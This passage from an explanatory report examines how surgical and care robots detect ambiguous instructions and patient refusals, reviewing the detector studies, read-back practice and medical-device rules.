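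Suppose the raters give 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the mean is 7 and the variance is 2.5. Unusualness is the distance between this mean and a label's average, plus half the variance. If labelled ambiguous instructions average 6.5 and clear ones average 2, the unusualness is 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 for "ambiguous" and 5 + 1.25 = 6.25 for "clear". The program then compares these values with those of 20 labelled instructions of each kind. If 8 of the ambiguous ones have an unusualness of at least 1.75, it computes (8 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 43%, and keeps "ambiguous". If none of the clear ones reach 6.25, it computes 1/21, or 5%, and rules out "clear", so the robot asks for clarification.

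Because the formula counts distance in both directions, it can make the robot ask about an unusually clear instruction. An instruction that all five raters score 0 is clearer than the average clear one. If such scores are rare enough, the program rules out both labels and the robot asks for clarification.

Davila and colleagues tested the program on 40 written instructions with two language models.

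| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions detected | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Clear instructions accepted | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 70% |

They also used 40 labelled instructions for calibration, but don't say whether these were the same 40 used in the test. If so, the test would be too easy, because the program would compare each instruction with a group that included it.

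If the sets were the same, the most unusual ambiguous instruction would get 2/21 (9.5%) and the next would get 3/21 (14%). The program could then rule out "ambiguous" for only one of the 20, yet it missed three with Gemma and four with Llama. So either the sets were different, or the program marked some of the "missed" instructions uncertain, in which case a robot would have asked about them.

The results for each type of ambiguity are even less reliable. With five instructions of each type, the reported detection rates add up to 16 detections with Gemma and 12 with Llama, which doesn't match the totals of 17 and 16. Both models reportedly detected only three of the five ambiguities that could cause harm, the type that matters most. These were small models that a hospital could run on its own computer, and newer ones would probably do better.

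### What a miss and a needless question cost

Half the test instructions were ambiguous. If only 20 of a surgeon's 200 instructions were ambiguous, a robot with Gemma's rates would catch 17 and miss 3, and it would also ask about 36 of the 180 clear ones. About two thirds of its questions would be needless. At 4 seconds each, the needless questions would take less than two and a half minutes in total, but some would come while the surgeon was trying to stop a bleed.

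The harm from missing an ambiguous instruction depends on the action. If the robot moves the camera the wrong way, the surgeon can correct it in perhaps 3 seconds, less time than a question would take, so the robot should move the camera without asking, however unclear the instruction is. If the robot cuts the wrong duct, the patient may need another operation. Under the pump-station rule, the robot would then ask at almost any level of doubt, and a detector that misses 3 in 20 ambiguous instructions is not good enough to decide when to skip the question. This program uses one threshold for all instructions, which can't suit both moving the camera and cutting.

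The detector also has to be fast. In *Beyond Single Models*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) had three language models debate whether instructions about moving coloured blocks were ambiguous. Debate raised one model's success rate from 28.3% to 76.7%, but lowered the best model's from 80.0% to 48.3%. The debates took 22.5 to 28.1 seconds on average, far too long for a surgeon waiting for an instrument. Every instruction the models judged was ambiguous, so the test didn't measure needless questions, and a program that always asked could have done well.

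### Adding what the camera sees

Surgeons often use ambiguous words, but the visual context usually makes their meaning clear. Brian, Sterponi and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity in robotic surgical instruction*, recorded four instructors teaching robotic surgery to an actor who made scripted mistakes. Of 206 pieces of instruction, 86% contained ambiguous wording such as "right here", "it" or "to the left". A robot that relied only on the words and asked about each ambiguous instruction would have interrupted about every 45 seconds.

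In 53% of the cases, the wording was ambiguous and the instructor didn't point or draw on the screen. Brian and colleagues count all of these as ambiguous even in context. This probably overcounts, because "pull it" is clear enough when the screen shows one loose thread. The study didn't measure whether a learner would have misunderstood. Teaching also involves more explanation than giving orders to an assistant.

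*Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) describes the Nagoya group's second detector, which combines the surgeon's instruction with the endoscope image. One program finds the instruments and organs, and a vision-language model describes their state, such as "grasper is present and holding tissue". A language model then uses a list of what each instrument can do to each kind of tissue. If the surgeon says "cut" and the image shows one cutting tool next to one piece of tissue, the robot can infer which tool and tissue the surgeon means.

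The language model flags up to three problems: a missing tool, an impossible action, and an unclear target. Conformal prediction then uses these flags to determine whether the robot acts or asks for clarification.

The researchers took 180 scenes from videos of gallbladder removals and paired each with a request. They tested the system on the 60 requests that were ambiguous in words but clear from the image:

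| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Resolved correctly | 35 |
| Still ambiguous | 9 |
| Flagged as uncertain | 16 |

The robot would have asked about the 25 requests in the last two groups. A perfect detector that read only the words would have asked about all 60, so using the image could eliminate more than half of the questions. Davila and colleagues present the 16 uncertain cases as unsafe actions avoided. They were also needless questions, because an observer could have resolved every request in this test from the image.

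The test can't show how often the robot would act when it should have asked, because the researchers left out the requests that the image can't resolve. They put those in the calibration set, along with the requests that were clear from the start. Putting different kinds of requests in the two sets also undermines the statistical guarantee, because conformal prediction requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. The table doesn't report how often the robot confidently misread requests, which is the number a surgeon would want first.

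Neither detector has controlled a robot in live surgery. The first was tested on written text and the second on recorded scenes, so nobody has measured how surgeons would react to the questions.

### Reading orders back

Clinical teams already use closed-loop communication to catch misunderstandings. One person gives an order, the listener repeats it, and the first person confirms or corrects it. The listener repeats every order that the team has agreed to cover, even when nothing seems wrong, whereas a robot that relies on a detector asks for clarification only when it detects a possible mismatch.

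Medical teams often do a poor job of repeating spoken orders back to confirm them. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports on orders recorded by a student standing within five feet of the lead doctor in a US trauma unit. Staff repeated 73.5% of the medication orders. But of the 60 read-backs whose timing the student noted, 34 came after the patient had received the drug or blood, too late to prevent a mistake.

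Only 14.1% of the medication orders included the drug, the dose and the route. But teams often assume that a drug goes into a vein, and 57.7% of orders included at least the drug and the dose. A text-based detector built without this convention would ask for clarification on six orders in seven.

Some conventions are less safe. None of the 21 orders for blood specified both the product and the type, and 11 specified neither, as in "Hang a unit of blood." The hospital began the study after a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood because of an incomplete order. A nurse who repeated "a unit of blood" would have completed the closed-loop exchange without revealing that the order was incomplete.

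The evidence that read-back helps is encouraging but limited. *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (2017), by El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues, analysed 387 orders from videos of 89 emergencies involving injured children. Teams closed the loop on 26.1% of the orders. At any given moment, an outstanding order was 3.6 times as likely to be completed if the team had closed the loop (a hazard ratio of 3.6). The study did not randomise which orders were repeated, so staff may simply have repeated the orders they were about to carry out. It also measured only speed, not errors.

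StatPearls, a medical reference work, concludes that there is little empirical evidence for closed-loop communication in healthcare, although it has a better record in aviation. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, a 2024 study of trauma teams, found that teams used closed-loop communication less in real emergencies than in simulations, and that most confirmations were just "yes" or "OK".

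A robot wouldn't forget to read back an instruction before acting, but it should state its interpretation rather than repeat the surgeon's words. If the surgeon says "cut it", the reply "cutting it" confirms only that the robot heard, while "cutting the duct between the two clips" lets the surgeon notice a wrong target. In the protamine case, "giving all the protamine now" would have revealed the resident's mistake, which "giving protamine" would have hidden.

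Someone also has to choose which orders the robot reads back. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, a 2012 survey of surgical staff, reports this choice as one of the greatest difficulties. A reasonable starting point is for the robot to read back any order it can't undo and wait for a "yes", but carry out reversible orders, such as camera movements, straight away. A mismatch detector would then be useful mainly for orders in between, such as those about how hard to pull on tissue.

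### Feeding, dressing and rehabilitation

In care, the robot is often touching the person whose intent matters. A feeding robot brings a spoon to someone's mouth, a dressing robot pulls a sleeve over an arm, and an exoskeleton moves the wearer's legs. People can change their minds partway through any of these tasks, and may show it by closing their mouth, pulling back an arm or stiffening a leg.

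These signs are ambiguous. Someone who pulls an arm out of a sleeve may be in pain, may not want the shirt, or may have an itchy nose. The sleeve also hides the arm from the camera. In an exoskeleton, the wearer's resistance can come from refusal, tiredness, pain or a muscle spasm.

Whichever explanation is right, the robot should stop pushing and reduce the force before it tries to find out the cause. This differs from the pump station, where the first response depends on the cause because a cracked seal and a twisted one need different parts. The cause still matters for what the robot does next, since a spasm may pass in seconds while a refusal should end the exercise.

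Recognising deliberate signals from a new user is harder. Carminati and colleagues' armband missed most "stop" movements by people whose data it had not been trained on. An exoskeleton that reads muscle activity can also misinterpret its wearer's movements. If it were wrong one time in six, like the system that detected squats early, it could throw the wearer off balance. A stop button, or a limit on force that lets the wearer overpower the machine, is safer than relying on recognition if the wearer is strong enough to use it.

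### When movements and answers are both weak evidence

Many of the people who would benefit most from a care robot are also the hardest for it to understand. Tremor and other involuntary movements make gestures unreliable. Aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, can make someone say "yes" when they mean "no". A person with dementia may forget the question before answering it, or agree out of politeness.

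These problems can combine. In an invented example, a robot feeding someone estimates a 10% probability that the person wants to stop. The person turns their head away, and the robot asks, "Do you want to stop?" They say "yes".

| | Steady movement, reliable speech | Involuntary movement, aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a head turn if they want to stop | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a head turn if they want more | 5% | 40% |
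| Belief in "stop" after the head turn | 64% | 18% |
| Chance that the answer is what they mean | 98% | 70% |
| Belief in "stop" after the "yes" | 99% | 34% |

In the second case, a robot that acted on the more likely intent would keep feeding someone who had turned away and said they wanted to stop. That is unacceptable even though the arithmetic is correct, because an unwanted spoonful can choke the person and takes away their control over their own body, while withdrawing the spoon delays the meal by a few seconds. The robot should withdraw the spoon when the probability that the person wants to stop is 34%, or even 18%.

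This makes meals slow, because the robot would also withdraw 40% of the spoonfuls the person wanted. It is better to change the step, as with the cover that ruins a pump. The robot can hold the spoon a few centimetres from the lips and wait for the person to lean forward and take it. Nothing then enters their mouth by default, so they don't need to refuse in a way the robot can recognise.

People who can't lean forward need another signal they can produce reliably, such as a long blink, a switch under one finger or a steady look at the spoon. A carer or therapist can help find one. The robot should learn the signal from that person's own examples. A few examples of each movement helped Carminati and colleagues' program a great deal, though a tremor would probably make this harder.

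A robot can filter out much of a person's tremor by averaging their movement over a second or so, but this delays its response. The delay is safe only when the person is signaling the robot to start an action. The robot should therefore stop at the first sign that the person wants it to, and wait for a sustained signal before starting.

Questions also need a different form. Someone with aphasia may find it easier to choose between a bowl of soup and a pot of yoghurt when shown both than when asked about them. The robot can then swap the sides and offer the choice again. If the person picks the same side both times, they may be choosing by habit, so their preference is still unclear. For someone with dementia, the robot should ask about each step just before it happens and treat the answer as valid only for that step.

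Some people can't express an intent at all, for example under anaesthesia or in the last stages of dementia. No trigger or wording solves this, because the robot has nobody to ask about the patient's own wishes at that moment. It has to follow a plan that other people made, ideally based on what the patient wanted earlier. It should still treat grimacing or pulling away as a reason to stop and call someone. (The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't apply to watching a patient for distress.)

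### When patient, carer and clinician disagree

Suppose a therapist has prescribed 20 steps in a robotic exoskeleton. After 12, the patient stiffens and says "enough". His daughter tells the robot to continue, saying he always complains at this point. The therapist, the patient and the daughter have each stated a clear intent, but the three conflict.

As with two workers who want different parts, someone has to set a rule in advance. A sensible rule would let the patient stop the exercise at any time, let the therapist set limits such as speed and number of steps, and let the daughter stop the robot but not restart it after the patient has refused. The robot can tell the therapist what the daughter said, and the therapist may know that the patient complains but is glad afterwards.

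Carers are often the best interpreters of someone who can't speak clearly, but their own aims may also influence their answers. For example, a carer may want to finish feeding one patient before the next. The robot should therefore record a carer's answer as the carer's view, not the patient's. If it learns from these answers as if they were the patient's, it may gradually learn to serve the carer instead of the patient.

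The case is harder if the patient lacks the capacity to decide, which can happen with advanced dementia. Someone else may then have the legal authority to decide, and continuing despite resistance may sometimes be justified. A robot shouldn't judge anyone's capacity from their movements or answers. It should stop and leave the decision to the person responsible for it.

### What medical-device rules require

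Regulators treat a misunderstanding between a person and a device as a risk that the manufacturer must control. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible and to consider users' training and their medical and physical conditions, including disabilities. A manufacturer of a feeding robot for people with tremor therefore can't treat errors caused by the tremor as misuse.

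In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US FDA asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, where a user's mistake could cause serious harm, and to test them with representative users in realistic conditions. It recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct user group. An ambiguous instruction from the surgeon can cause the same wrong cut as a robot's misreading of a clear one, so manufacturers need to test for both.

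A test with 15 people is enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. It has a 79% chance of including someone affected by a problem that occurs in one user in ten, but a 14% chance if the problem occurs in one in a hundred. A robot could therefore pass even if it misreads refusals in rare cases. To detect these errors, the manufacturer would need recordings from many more users and monitoring after the robot goes on sale.

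Lee and colleagues argue that regulation has not kept pace with the growing autonomy of surgical robots. *The robotic PIANO* recommends that each automated function should come with a statement of the conditions it needs, its uncertainty, how it hands control back, who can override it and who is accountable. For a robot that interprets instructions, the stated uncertainty should include how often it acts on a wrong interpretation without asking, measured on requests like those it will receive in use.
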